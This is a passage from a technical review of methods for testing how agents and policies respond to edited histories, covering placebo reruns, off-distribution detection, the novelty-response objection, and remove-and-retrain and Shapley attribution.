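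Setting a model's temperature to zero, so that it always picks the most probable next token, doesn't guarantee identical runs. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs of coding agents. For one model, the typical pair of runs first differed at token 5 under normal sampling and at token 56 under temperature zero. Small numerical differences in how servers process requests can change a token. In one case, two runs at temperature zero matched for 93 tokens before one continued with a plan to "search" for a piece of code and the other with a plan to "check" it. Only the second fixed the bug.

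The remaining option is to repeat queries and subtract what happens without an edit. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, do this for failed runs of office-work agents. They restore the run to an earlier step, replace the agent's action with a proposed correction $a'$, and let the agent continue five times. They also put the agent's own original action $a_t$ through the same procedure five times, which they call a placebo. If $Y_j$ is 1 when continuation $j$ succeeds and 0 when it fails, the score of a correction at step $t$ is

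$$\hat{\rho}(t, a') = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5} Y_j(t, a') - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5} Y_j(t, a_t).$$

The placebo accounts for the agent's chance of recovering by itself and for any effect of the restart. Five continuations give a coarse estimate, since each rate can only change in steps of 20 percentage points. Canale and Soulis therefore kept only runs that ended the same way nearly every time under the placebo, which excluded 40 of 143 candidates.

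Averaging repeated reruns can't replace the placebo. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) points out that averaging reduces random noise but can't generally remove a systematic shift. For instance, if restoring a run changed the time shown in an agent's transcript, every edited rerun would contain that change, however many the experimenter averaged. Placebo reruns, which follow the same procedure without the edit, would contain it too, so subtracting their results would remove it.

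Unedited reruns also show how large a change must be to count as more than noise. *Credit Without Ground Truth* (2026) computes a noise floor for each turn of an agent's run, defined as the standard deviation of the outcome when that turn is replayed unchanged.

### Self-swaps and a past that repeats the present

When a test replaces a policy's history with one from another episode, the equivalent of a placebo is a self-swap, which replaces the history with an exact copy of itself. Liao and Cao used self-swaps to calibrate their tests of how much Octo-Small's movements depend on the previous camera frame. Those tests replaced the model's internal activations for that frame, not the frame itself.

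Octo-Small generates movements from random noise, so even a self-swap, which replaces activations with the model's own, changed its actions by about 0.15. Swapping in donor activations from another episode at the network's first layer changed them by 0.666. At the last layer, the change was 0.162 with donor activations and 0.158 with the model's own. Without the self-swap for comparison, an experimenter might have reported 0.162 as a small effect of history when nearly all of it was noise.

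Liao and Cao subtract the floor from every measurement. This can understate small effects, because the distances produced by noise and by a real shift don't add directly. If noise and a real shift would each produce a distance of 0.15 alone, and they point in unrelated directions, together they produce about 0.21. Subtracting the floor then leaves about 0.06 instead of 0.15.

Octo-Small's activations for the previous frame contained almost no information that was missing from the current frame. To measure this, Liao and Cao predicted the previous frame from the current one, then tried to recover from the activations only what that prediction missed. They tried 81 versions of this test without finding more. Results were similar for a larger version of the model, which reached an $R^2$ of only 0.015, and for CronusVLA, which has a different architecture and scored −0.011.

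Octo-Small relied more on the past only when the current frame was completely black. This may be because a copy of the present adds little while the camera view is clear. Blurring or partly covering the frame made no significant difference. With the blackout, the shift caused by donor activations at layer 4 rose from 0.087 to 0.141, an increase of 0.054 (95% confidence interval 0.028 to 0.079). The increase disappeared from layer 6 onwards. In CronusVLA, the blackout lowered the shift from 0.0498 to 0.0357.

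Liao and Cao's measurements indicate that Octo-Small uses its history to some extent even with a clear view, and relies on it more heavily only when it loses nearly all of that view. With a clear view, donor activations at the first layer shifted the movement by 0.356 after subtraction of the floor. This contradicts Liao and Cao's conclusion that the model uses its history only during a blackout.

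The change in action also depends on the layer at which activations are replaced. By the later layers, the parts of the network that produce the movement have already used the previous frame's activations, so replacing them there has little effect. A null result at those layers doesn't mean that the past had no influence. Replacing activations at the first layer is closer to editing the input. In a separate test that edited the input, masking the previous frame shifted each dimension of the movement by 0.425 on average, and swapping in a frame from another episode shifted it by 0.527.

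Liao and Cao also checked the direction of the shift. In CronusVLA, inserting history from a donor episode moved the action towards the model's action in that episode, more than a random insertion did. In Octo-Small, inserting activations from the previous, clear frame during a blackout did not bring the movement closer to normal. But that frame was already in the model's input, so the insertion may have added no new information.

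If editing an event in the input history leaves the action unchanged, the policy may ignore the event, or it may get the same information from elsewhere in the history. For example, a robot in a corridor might be trained to leave if an alarm sounds or a lamp turns on. If both happen, deleting only one of them from the history doesn't change the robot's action, even though its decision depends entirely on the two together.

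The same thing happens to the firefighters in Moghaddasi's simulator. Each one's credit is the amount of burning that its action prevents, found by replaying the step without that action. If two of them treat the same cells in the same way, removing either treatment alone changes nothing, so both get zero credit even if together they stopped the fire.

An experimenter can check for redundancy by deleting all traces of the event together, or by inserting one trace into a history that has none. It also helps to choose decisions where the current observation doesn't contain the answer. The corridor robot's decision at step 6 was designed this way, but such decisions may be rare in ordinary recordings. An object disappeared from view between one frame and the next in at most three of Liao and Cao's 250 pairs of frames.

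### Rerunning search and web agents

An agent that chooses its own searches determines much of its later history, so the experimenter has to rerun the agent from the edit onwards to measure a total effect. Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee (2026) did this in *Bridge Evidence* with an agent that ran on the language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It could make up to four Wikipedia searches per question and read up to ten paragraphs after each search. The researchers deleted one paragraph at a time and reran everything that followed, collecting 23,322 comparisons from a sample of 1,000 questions.

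For one question, the agent had to find the political party of Hawaii's sixth governor, who had passed bills on global warming. Its first search returned a paragraph that named the governor, Linda Lingle, but not her party. The agent used her name in its next query and found the party. Without the first paragraph, it would not have known whom to look up.

Keeping the later history here would understate the paragraph's importance. If the experimenter deleted the paragraph but left the next search and its results in the transcript, the agent could still identify the party from them. The direct effect would be close to zero even though the paragraph made the answer possible. The agent's next query plays the same role as the lamp, except that the agent, not the environment, produced it.

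Mukhopadhyay and colleagues measured how each deletion changed the quality of the final answer, the next query's success in finding the relevant paragraphs, and the number of turns. The median change was zero on all three. The average changes were also small, and the final answer was slightly better on average without the deleted paragraph. But individual results varied widely, and the change in answer quality had a standard deviation of 0.41 on a scale from −1 to 1.

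They combined the three changes into one score and found that 36.85% of paragraphs scored above the value that indicates no effect. A separate model, given only the question and the paragraph, had rated most of these useless. They ran the agent at temperature zero on identical hardware and argue that any remaining randomness would not affect conclusions drawn from so many cases.

That argument is stronger for averages than for counts. Random differences between two runs will push some paragraphs above zero and others below it, and a larger sample doesn't reduce the share above zero. Since the average combined score was slightly below the point of no effect, some of the 36.85% could be due to chance. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues don't report any reruns without a deletion, which would have shown how much was. The Lingle example is more convincing than the count because readers can follow the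 name from the paragraph into the query.

Adding such a baseline with five continuations per deletion, the number Canale and Soulis used, would require more than 116,000 reruns, not counting any unedited ones. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues consider this kind of replay far too computationally demanding to use during training, even without repeats.

In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026) concluded that reruns of a web agent on live websites were no longer comparable after a single step. The agent picks from a list of actions available on each page. The researchers removed the action it had chosen at the first step and ran it again. One step later, the two runs chose the same action in only 28.1% of pairs. The pages they had reached had a word overlap of 0.52, meaning that about half of all the distinct words on the two pages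 appeared on both.

Some of this divergence was unavoidable, because removing the chosen action forced the agent to do something else. Websites can also change between visits, and the agent might have taken a different route even without the edit. Aghzal and colleagues give no figures for unedited reruns, so we can't separate these causes. In Mehta's search tasks, repeated runs of Llama under identical conditions first diverged at the second step for 50.5% of questions, compared with 4% to 6% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. The baseline therefore has to come from unedited reruns of the same agent on the same task.

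The experimenter can measure the immediate response to an edit by comparing the first action after it, while the two histories still differ only in the edited event. Once the runs reach different pages, differences between later actions are weak evidence of a response to the edit, because each agent is now responding to a different page. To measure the total effect over an episode, the experimenter has to compare final outcomes, averaged over enough edited and unedited reruns to distinguish the effect from noise.

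## Impossible, off-policy and off-distribution histories

Deleting only the alarm leaves the corridor robot with a history that the corridor can't produce. An edited history can also contain actions the policy would almost never take, or be unlike anything in the policy's training data. A history can have any one of these three properties without the other two.

### The probability of a history

A history builds up in turns. The environment supplies an observation, the policy chooses an action, and the environment responds with the next observation. The probability of the whole history is the product of the probabilities at each turn:

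$$P(h_t) = \underbrace{p(o_0)\prod_{k=0}^{t-1} p(o_{k+1} \mid h_k, a_k)}_{\text{environment}} \;\times\; \underbrace{\prod_{k=0}^{t-1} \pi(a_k \mid h_k)}_{\text{policy}}$$

*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) uses the same split. Its environment term is the probability of the observations when someone imposes the actions, so it doesn't depend on the policy.

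Suppose the alarm sounds in one episode in ten, and the robot always rolls forward before step 6, so every policy factor is 1. A history with the alarm and the lamp then has probability 0.1, and a quiet history has probability 0.9. If the experimenter deletes only the alarm, the result is an impossible history, in which the lamp flashes at step 4 after a quiet step 3. That flash has probability zero in the corridor, so the whole product is zero whatever the robot does.

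The corridor also doesn't determine what would happen next. The probability of the next observation is the probability of the longer history divided by that of the shorter one. Here both are zero, so the result is undefined. Under the definition Viteri and colleagues use, an environment's behavior doesn't include responses after an impossible history. A simulator might still produce a next frame, but that frame would depend on the programmer's choices.

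In an off-policy history, every environment factor is positive but at least one policy factor is tiny. An edit can make a history off-policy without changing any action. For example, an experimenter might insert a pedestrian into the early frames of a recording in which a car drives on at full speed. This history is possible, but a policy that brakes for pedestrians would almost never produce it. Each policy factor depends on the history before it, so inserting the pedestrian makes the recorded actions improbable.

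A small product of action probabilities doesn't by itself show that a history is off-policy. A policy that takes 100 actions, each with probability 0.5, gives a product of about $10^{-30}$ without doing anything unusual. Actions with very low individual probability are better evidence, as is a product much smaller than those of the policy's own histories of the same length. A deterministic policy gives every action but one a probability of zero at each step. A history containing one of the other actions is still possible, because the zero comes from the policy, not the environment.

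The formula for $P(h_t)$ has no term for training data. Demonstrations come from people or other policies, whose action probabilities differ from those of $\pi$. A randomised simulator may switch the lamp on and off regardless of the alarm, so training can include histories that the real corridor can't produce. A language model's training text includes fiction and conversations that the model would never write itself. A policy can also produce histories unlike those it was trained on. The keypad robot of Sobol Mark and colleagues learned from expert demonstrations, but its own attempts were unlike them.

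### Five hard cases

| History | Can the environment produce it? | Would this policy act this way? | Is it like the training data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm without lamp, and the bulb never fails | No | Yes | No |
| Alarm without lamp, and the bulb can fail | Yes, rarely | Yes | Probably not |
| Alarm at step 3 without the flash that always follows at step 200 | No | Yes | Yes, in every short stretch |
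| Robot reverses at step 2, then rolls on | Yes | No | Yes, if demonstrators did this |
| Grey frame in place of step 3 | No | Yes | Yes, if training included masked frames |

The first two cases may involve the same recording. If the bulb fails once in 10,000 alarms, an alarm without a lamp occurs in one episode in 100,000. A training set of 10,000 episodes then has about a 90% chance of containing no such episode. If it contains none, the policy would learn from the same data in either corridor and respond to the edited history in the same way. Whether the history is impossible depends on whether the bulb can fail, which can't be determined from that training data.

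In the third case, the alarm and the missing flash are nearly 200 steps apart, in a longer corridor where the lamp responds late. Any few seconds of the history look ordinary, and a policy with a short memory may never receive both parts of the contradiction. Even in the original corridor, a robot with a stack of three frames receives only steps 4, 5 and 6. After the experimenter deletes the alarm, the robot's input is exactly what it received in many training episodes. Familiarity therefore depends on the part of the history that reaches the policy.

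The history in which the robot reverses is off-policy, but it may not be off-distribution. If the demonstrators sometimes reversed the robot to straighten it, the training data contain that movement even if the finished policy never makes it.

A grey frame is impossible if the camera never produces one, though an experimenter could count random masking during training as part of the training environment. Either way, whether the policy has seen similar histories depends on how frames were masked in training. Bansal and colleagues, for instance, sometimes removed the whole trail of past positions when training their driving policy, but a trail missing a single point would still have been new to it.

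### Likelihood under a sequence model

An experimenter can often check whether a history is possible by studying the environment, and whether it is off-policy by reading the policy's probabilities. It is harder to measure how familiar a history is to the policy, but this matters because an unfamiliar input may by itself change the policy's action.

The policy's own confidence is a poor guide to whether an edited history is off-distribution. In *Uncertainty Estimation and Out-of-Distribution Detection for Counterfactual Explanations*, Delaney, Greene and Keane (2021) trained a network to recognise handwritten digits and then showed it pictures of clothing. It often gave a probability of about 99% that a shirt was an eight. A score based on distances to training examples was more reliable, as it was significantly lower for clothing than for digits.

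Another option is to train a sequence model on the policy's training histories. The model gives each step a probability based on the steps before it, and multiplying these probabilities gives a likelihood for any edited history. A low likelihood should mean the history is unlike those in training.

With images, the result can be the opposite. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues trained Glow, a generative model, on photographs of animals and vehicles, then tested it on photographs of house numbers (*Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, 2018). Glow averaged 3.464 bits per pixel value on new photographs of animals and vehicles and 2.389 on house numbers, where fewer bits mean a higher likelihood. Over a whole image, this favours the unfamiliar pictures by about 3,300 bits. They found the same reversal in PixelCNN, which predicts an image one pixel at a time, much as a sequence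 model predicts a history.

This happens partly because likelihood tends to rise as images become simpler, as *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019) found. A grey frame might therefore score as very familiar even if training never included one. *Perplexity from PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality* (2022) reports a similar effect in text, where a language model assigns the text a higher probability when a passage is repeated. An edit that fills a gap by copying footage of a quiet stretch of corridor could make the history score as more familiar than the original recording.

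A history can be unusual because its likelihood is too high. Suppose an alarm sounds with probability 0.1 at each of 100 steps. The most probable single history has no alarms, but it occurs in only about one episode in 38,000. Most episodes contain several alarms. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) therefore proposed checking whether an input's likelihood is close to the usual value, and flagging inputs whose likelihood is too high or too low. This caught several of the cases that a test for low likelihood alone had missed.

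*Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2020) shows that both approaches can fail even with a perfect model. For continuous inputs such as joint angles, a likelihood is a density, and its value depends on the units or coordinates used. A suitable change of coordinates gives every input the same density, so neither approach can single out the unusual ones. This objection doesn't apply to text tokens, whose probabilities stay the same if we relabel them.

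Improving the model may not help either. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) give an example in which familiar values centre on 0 and unfamiliar ones on 2. A correct model rates an unfamiliar value of 0.5 as more likely than a familiar value of −1.5. A bad model centred far to the left would separate the two groups better, because it rates lower values as more likely. They found the same pattern with image features: detection steadily improved as they made a model fit the training data less well. *OOD Detection with immature Models* (2025) also reports that partly trained models did at least as well as fully trained ones, and mostly better.

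The input to a likelihood model may matter more than the model's quality. In *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations*, Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025) computed likelihoods from a pretrained network's internal features instead of from pixels, and matched the best existing methods. This suggests measuring familiarity on a policy's own features if it first turns images into features. The problem remains open, though, and *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) lists five earlier attempts to correct or reinterpret likelihood scores.

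A language model can assign a high likelihood to text that isn't in its training data. Wuhrmann, Kucherenko and Kucharavy (2025), in *Low-Perplexity LLM-Generated Sequences and Where To Find Them*, collected 4,701 six-token passages in which the model gave every token a probability of at least 0.9. Only 41% occurred word for word in its training data. The true share may be somewhat higher, because their search tool divided text into tokens differently from the model. The other passages may still resemble the training data in meaning, so the result is evidence against equating likelihood with exact repetition, but weaker evidence about familiarity in general.

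Averaging over a long history can also hide an impossible step. Suppose 99 steps each have a negative log-probability of 1 bit, and one contradictory step has an estimated probability of 1 in 1,000, or about 10 bits. The average rises only from 1 to 1.09 bits. Reporting the least probable step as well as the average would reveal the contradiction, provided the model has learned that the lamp follows the alarm.

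### A classifier for edited histories

Likelihood measures how probable a history is among the training data. As Li and colleagues point out, deciding whether an input came from somewhere else also requires its probability under that other source. With edited histories, the other source is the experimenter's own editing procedure, which can produce as many examples as needed. The experimenter can therefore train a classifier to tell edited histories from real ones. With equal numbers of each, an ideal classifier's odds that a history is edited are

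$$\frac{P(h \mid \text{edited})}{P(h \mid \text{real})}.$$

If the classifier does no better than chance on new episodes, it can't detect the edits. That is reassuring only if the classifier receives everything the policy receives and is good enough to detect differences.

A classifier's success is harder to interpret, because its accuracy doesn't show how strange the edited histories are to the policy. In the corridor, the classifier could identify every edited history by its combination of a lamp and no alarm, which no real history has. But it might be just as accurate by detecting faint compression marks where the experimenter spliced two videos, and the policy may ignore such marks.

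A classifier may also fail on edits that differ from its training examples. Li and colleagues trained an image classifier to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of an extra class for everything else. It put bottles and cans in the extra class, but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. An experimenter should therefore train the classifier on the kind of edit under test and check it on episodes it hasn't seen.

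### Disagreement among separately trained policies

Policies trained from different random starting weights may agree on familiar histories and disagree on unfamiliar ones. In the corridor, some might leave in response to the alarm and others in response to the lamp. They would behave identically in every real episode but differently when the experimenter deletes the lamp. But if the lamp is easier to learn from, all of them might follow it and so agree on a history that never appeared in training. As *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026) notes, measuring disagreement does not directly compare new inputs with the training inputs.

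Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy (2026), in *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?*, found this kind of agreement in networks that process graphs such as molecules and road maps. Separately trained networks consistently made very similar predictions. Combining five of them raised the likelihood of the correct answers by less than 1% in classification tasks, compared with about 20% in well-known image benchmarks. The gains were no larger when the test data differed from the training data.

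*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) gives an example in which disagreement between networks is a misleading measure of uncertainty. A hidden coin flip determines the answers in one region, but all the training data come from another region and reveal nothing about the flip. The best prediction is 50:50, and well-trained networks all learn to give it. In an experiment with eight networks, disagreement fell from 0.231 to 0.00035 during training, while the true uncertainty about the flip stayed at 0.368.

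Disagreement can also be too large. If many solutions fit the training data equally well, trained networks still reflect some of the randomness in their starting weights. In the linear models that Young analyses, doubling the scale of those weights quadruples the variance between predictions. An experimenter could therefore make the same history look more or less familiar by changing this training setting.

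### Detectors tested on altered episodes

Most of this evidence comes from images and text, but *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) tested eight detectors on altered episodes from a policy that lands a simulated spacecraft. It scored each detector by how often it rated an altered moment stranger than an unaltered one at the same step, so guessing would score 0.5. When some sensor readings were shuffled across time, the best detector scored 0.999, even though each reading was plausible by itself.

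Delays were much harder to detect. The delayed recordings kept their original actions, but from partway through, each observation was replaced with one from up to ten steps earlier. The best score was 0.697, and catching 95% of the altered moments would have meant flagging about 85% of the unaltered ones too. Detectors that measure how common each observation is can't detect a delay, because every delayed observation is ordinary. The best detector measured disagreement among several models that predicted each observation from the previous observation and action. Its score averaged 0.720 across all nine kinds of alteration.

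Most of the detectors tended to give higher scores later in an episode, even when the episode was unaltered. In these unaltered episodes, one detector distinguished late steps from early ones with a score of 0.812. An experimenter should therefore compare an edited history with unedited histories at the same step.

Detectors built for robots may not receive enough of the history. The detector in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) receives only the last two observations, to avoid overfitting to past data. Such a detector couldn't detect that a lamp flash contradicts a silence many steps earlier.

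A detector can also respond to changes that don't affect the policy. Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, note that novelty detectors raise alarms even in new situations that a policy handles well. Their system therefore predicts a failure only when the observations are unfamiliar and the policy's proposed actions are unusually scattered. Their measure of scatter allows for several distinct good options, since a robot that could pass an obstacle on either side may propose very different movements in a familiar situation.

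## The argument that a changed action may only show a response to novelty

Suppose an experimenter inserts an alarm, without the lamp, into a quiet recording, and the corridor robot now leaves at step 6. It seems natural to conclude that the robot has learned to leave when it hears an alarm. A sceptic could object as follows:

1. The edited history is unlike any history in the robot's training.
2. Training therefore didn't fix what the robot does with that history.
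3. Its action there depends on the network's architecture, its random starting weights and accidents of how it generalises.
4. So the change in action doesn't show a learned reaction to the alarm.

Researchers who explain the outputs of image and text classifiers have long argued about this problem, because many of their methods also remove or replace parts of an input. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) warns that inputs with missing parts can distort a model's predictions and make importance scores based on those predictions unreliable. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls a model's behavior on such inputs "extrapolation, not interpretation".

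### Three policies that agree on every possible history

Three invented policies show why the worry is reasonable. The *alarm policy* leaves if the alarm sounded, and the *lamp policy* leaves if the lamp flashed. The *oddity policy* leaves if both happened and carries on if neither did, but it also leaves whenever the history couldn't have occurred in the corridor.

Let $e$ be 1 if the history contains the alarm and $\ell$ be 1 if it contains the lamp. If 1 stands for leaving, then for any combination of the two events the policies are

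$$\text{alarm: } e, \qquad \text{lamp: } e + (\ell - e), \qquad \text{oddity: } e + \ell(\ell - e).$$

In every possible history $\ell = e$, so the added terms vanish and the three policies act alike. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues, 2020) makes the same point about models in general. When the inputs always satisfy some constraint, such as $\ell - e = 0$, many models give identical outputs on all real data but differ on other inputs.

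Edits can separate some of these policies but not others:

| Edit | Alarm policy | Lamp policy | Oddity policy | Policies the edit can't separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete alarm and lamp | Changes | Changes | Changes | All three |
| Delete only the alarm | Changes | Same | Same | Lamp and oddity |
| Delete only the lamp | Same | Changes | Same | Alarm and oddity |
| Insert alarm and lamp | Changes | Changes | Changes | All three |
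| Insert only the alarm | Changes | Same | Changes | Alarm and oddity |
| Insert only the lamp | Same | Changes | Changes | Lamp and oddity |

The sceptic is therefore right about the opening example, where the robot could have either the alarm policy or the oddity policy. Deleting only the alarm from a recording that contains one would distinguish them, because the robot would then carry on under the alarm policy but still leave under the oddity policy.

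All six edits together leave one ambiguity. A policy that leaves if there was *either* an alarm or a lamp gives the same results as the oddity policy on every row. The two differ only on other strange histories, such as a quiet recording with one grey frame, where the oddity policy leaves and the either-signal policy carries on. Telling them apart requires a control edit that is odd but unrelated to alarms or lamps.

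A policy might also respond to strange histories by carrying on. Deleting only the alarm would then change its action, but inserting only the alarm would not. So a novelty response can look like a reaction to the alarm under a deletion or an insertion, depending on what the policy does when its input is strange.

Frye and colleagues trained a model much like the oddity policy to flag odd rows of 20 generated numbers. In 99% of rows, all 20 numbers were noisy readings of the same hidden value, either 0 or 1. In the other 1%, the first five were readings of the opposite value. The model flagged these odd rows with perfect accuracy. Frye and colleagues then used a standard method to find which numbers were responsible for each flag. The method splices parts of different rows together and records how the model's output changes.

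It picked the wrong numbers in about a quarter of cases with very little noise and two-thirds of cases with the most noise. The splicing had created rows with inconsistent numbers, and the detector was responding to those. When Frye and colleagues filled in the missing numbers with values that fitted the rest of the row, the error rate was much lower.

### What training leaves open

The sceptic's first step fails for some edits, such as deleting the alarm and the lamp together, but splicing ordinary parts together can easily produce something new. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, prove a simple case for edits to a network's internal activations. Suppose the natural activations fill a disc of radius $r$. Combining the horizontal coordinate of the rightmost point with the vertical coordinate of the top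 point gives a point $r\sqrt{2}$ from the centre, outside the disc. They also found that three common methods for editing or reconstructing activations in real models all moved the activations away from their natural distribution.

The sceptic is right in the second step that the training data are compatible with all three corridor policies, but it doesn't follow that training has no influence on how a policy responds to unfamiliar inputs. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found that as inputs become less familiar, a network's outputs often drift towards a constant close to the best guess it could make without seeing any input. They found this pattern across eight datasets of images and text, three training objectives and two kinds of architecture.

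They also looked for the mechanism and found that unfamiliar inputs tended to produce weaker signals in the later layers. The output therefore came mostly from the network's internal constants, which training had set close to the best guess possible without seeing the input. There were exceptions, including inputs designed to fool the network.

If alarms sound in one episode in ten, the best blind guess in the corridor is to leave with probability 0.10. The robot's action on an odd history might then mostly reflect how often robots left in the training data. In that case, the action would be neither arbitrary nor a sign of what the robot had learned about alarms. But Kang and colleagues tested classifiers and regression models, not policies acting on histories, and many of their inputs were strange as a whole, such as rotated digits or sketches of objects. An alarm without a lamp is made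 of familiar parts, so the drift toward the blind guess may be weaker.

The sceptic's premises show only that a changed action doesn't by itself establish a learned reaction. They don't rule one out, because an unfamiliar history still passes through weights that training on alarms has shaped. If the alarm policy leaves after an alarm without a lamp, it's applying something it learned to a new case, so the change in action reflects a learned reaction.

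### The edit still caused the change

The strongest objection to the novelty argument is that the experimenter changed only the input history. If the policy's weights and random numbers stayed the same but its action changed, the edit caused the change, however strange the edited history was.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) argued in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* that when accuracy falls after part of the input is removed, it's unclear whether the cause is the lost information or the unfamiliar input. Hase and colleagues replied that there is no such ambiguity for a single trained model. The model might have responded differently if the edited input had been familiar, but then it would have had different training data and been a different model.

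Their own objection is that the resulting explanation can be "socially misaligned", a term they take from earlier work and use when an explanation conveys a different kind of information from the kind people expect. People expect an importance score to reflect only what a model has learned to treat as evidence, but on unfamiliar inputs the score also depends partly on the random starting weights and the designer's choice of settings.

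Their example is a language model, BERT, trained to judge whether single words are positive or negative. To measure a word's importance, the experimenter replaces it with a mask token. Each input is one word long, so the altered input is always a single mask token, and every importance score depends on the model's output for it. Sentiment training never included that input, so the output depends mostly on the model's state before that training and on the training settings.

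Suppose the model is 98% confident that "excellent" is positive and 98% confident that "dreadful" is negative. If it rates the mask token as 80% likely to be positive, masking "excellent" lowers its confidence in the positive label by 18 percentage points, and masking "dreadful" lowers its confidence in the negative label by 78. If different starting weights had led it to rate the mask token as 20% likely to be positive, the two scores would swap, even though what it had learned about each word would be the same.

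Hase and colleagues argue from this kind of example and don't survey what people expect. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) gives some related evidence. Analysts compared several explanation methods, and the one they rated clearest fills in every missing input independently, which makes impossible combinations especially common. People may find an explanation clear even when it depends heavily on inputs that could never occur.

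As a remedy, Hase and colleagues propose including edited inputs in training. For each training text, they added a copy with the same label that kept only 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the tokens, chosen at random. This lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 percentage points across six datasets, but made the models up to 22.9 points more accurate on texts with missing tokens.

The new training also changed the importance results. One measure is how far a model's confidence falls when the experimenter removes the tokens that seem most important. When random search chose those tokens, the fall was smaller on every dataset after the new training, by up to 24 points. Hase and colleagues conclude that much of the apparent importance in ordinary models can come from the edited texts being unfamiliar. They don't guarantee that the new training removes all influence of the random starting weights.

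The remedy is harder to apply to the corridor because training on an alarm without a lamp requires a correct action for that history, and the corridor doesn't provide one. If the experimenter deletes the lamp from an alarm episode and keeps "leave" as the correct action, the robot learns to leave after an alarm alone. Deleting the alarm instead teaches it to leave after a lamp alone. Together these examples would teach it to leave after either signal, whatever it did before, so the test would measure a reaction that the experimenter had trained into it. Random masking of irrelevant steps avoids this problem, but it wouldn't make an alarm without a lamp familiar.

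*Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration* (2025) instead proposes calibrating the model on edited inputs, so that its stated probabilities match how often it is right. It argues that these tests give biased results when the model is poorly calibrated on such inputs. The corridor again has no correct action for an alarm without a lamp, so there is nothing to calibrate against.

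### Retraining after the removal

Hooker and colleagues proposed removing the information from the training data as well and training a new model. They called the method ROAR, for "remove and retrain". The new model learns that the filler carries no information, so any remaining loss of accuracy should come from the missing information.

They demonstrated the difference on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. A standard network classified 76.68% of intact photographs correctly, but only 0.5% after they replaced a random 90% of the input with average colour values. Networks that they trained from scratch on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%. The alteration therefore lowered accuracy by about 76 points for the standard network, but networks trained on altered photographs scored only about 13 points below its original accuracy. Most of the standard network's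 drop must have occurred because it had not been trained on such images.

A smaller experiment shows how this can distort a test of importance. Hooker and colleagues made a dataset with 16 features, only four of which carried information about the answer. They removed features in the worst possible order, with the 12 useless ones first. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, as if the useless features mattered, but with retraining it didn't fall until all 12 were gone.

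But Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained model is a different model, and that removing one of several redundant features may have no effect. Both problems are severe in the corridor. If the experimenter deletes either the alarm or the lamp from every training episode, a new robot can learn from the other and do just as well. Only deleting both would harm its performance. These results depend on the training data and not on the robot under test, so they would be the same whether that robot had the alarm policy, the lamp policy or the oddity policy.

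ROAR scores can also improve for reasons unrelated to the model. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, processed maps of important pixels in ways that couldn't add any information about the model, and the scores often improved. They traced this to a bias towards blurry maps.

### Explaining the model or the data

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) argue in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* that impossible inputs are the right ones to use. They distinguish a feature of the world from the number fed into a program. The lamp and the alarm are linked in the corridor, but their entries in the robot's input can be changed independently. The program's inputs cause its output, so to measure the effect of one input, the experimenter should set it by hand and leave the others unaffected.

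In Janzing and colleagues' simplest example, which is almost the alarm corridor, a model has two inputs that are always equal in the data but uses only one. They compare two ways to calculate an input's Shapley value, which is its average contribution over every order in which the inputs could become known. Both methods have to fill in the inputs that are still unknown. The *conditional* method uses values that occur alongside the known inputs, so the alarm always comes with the lamp. The *marginal* method ignores the known inputs, so the lamp flashes as often as it does overall, regardless of the alarm. They show that the conditional method gives credit to the input that the model doesn't use, while the marginal method gives it none.

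With alarms in one episode in ten, a robot that leaves after an alarm and a lamp is 0.90 more likely to leave than average. The two methods divide this 0.90 between the events as follows:

| Policy | Conditional: alarm / lamp | Marginal: alarm / lamp |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm policy | 0.45 / 0.45 | 0.90 / 0 |
| Lamp policy | 0.45 / 0.45 | 0 / 0.90 |
| Oddity policy | 0.45 / 0.45 | 0.45 / 0.45 |

The conditional method gives the same answer for all three policies because it uses only possible histories, and the policies act the same on those. The marginal method gives three different answers, which is a strong argument for using impossible histories. But its result for the oddity policy looks like an equal reaction to the alarm and the lamp, when the policy is partly reacting to the mismatch between them. The causal argument shows that an input affects the output, but not whether the model learned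 that effect from the event.

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) argues that the right method depends on the purpose. Someone who has been refused a loan wants to know what would change the bank's model, even if applicants' features usually occur together. Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict which borrowers would default, then set each applicant's features to average values in the order of importance given by each method. The marginal method's order lowered the predicted risk far more than the conditional method's.

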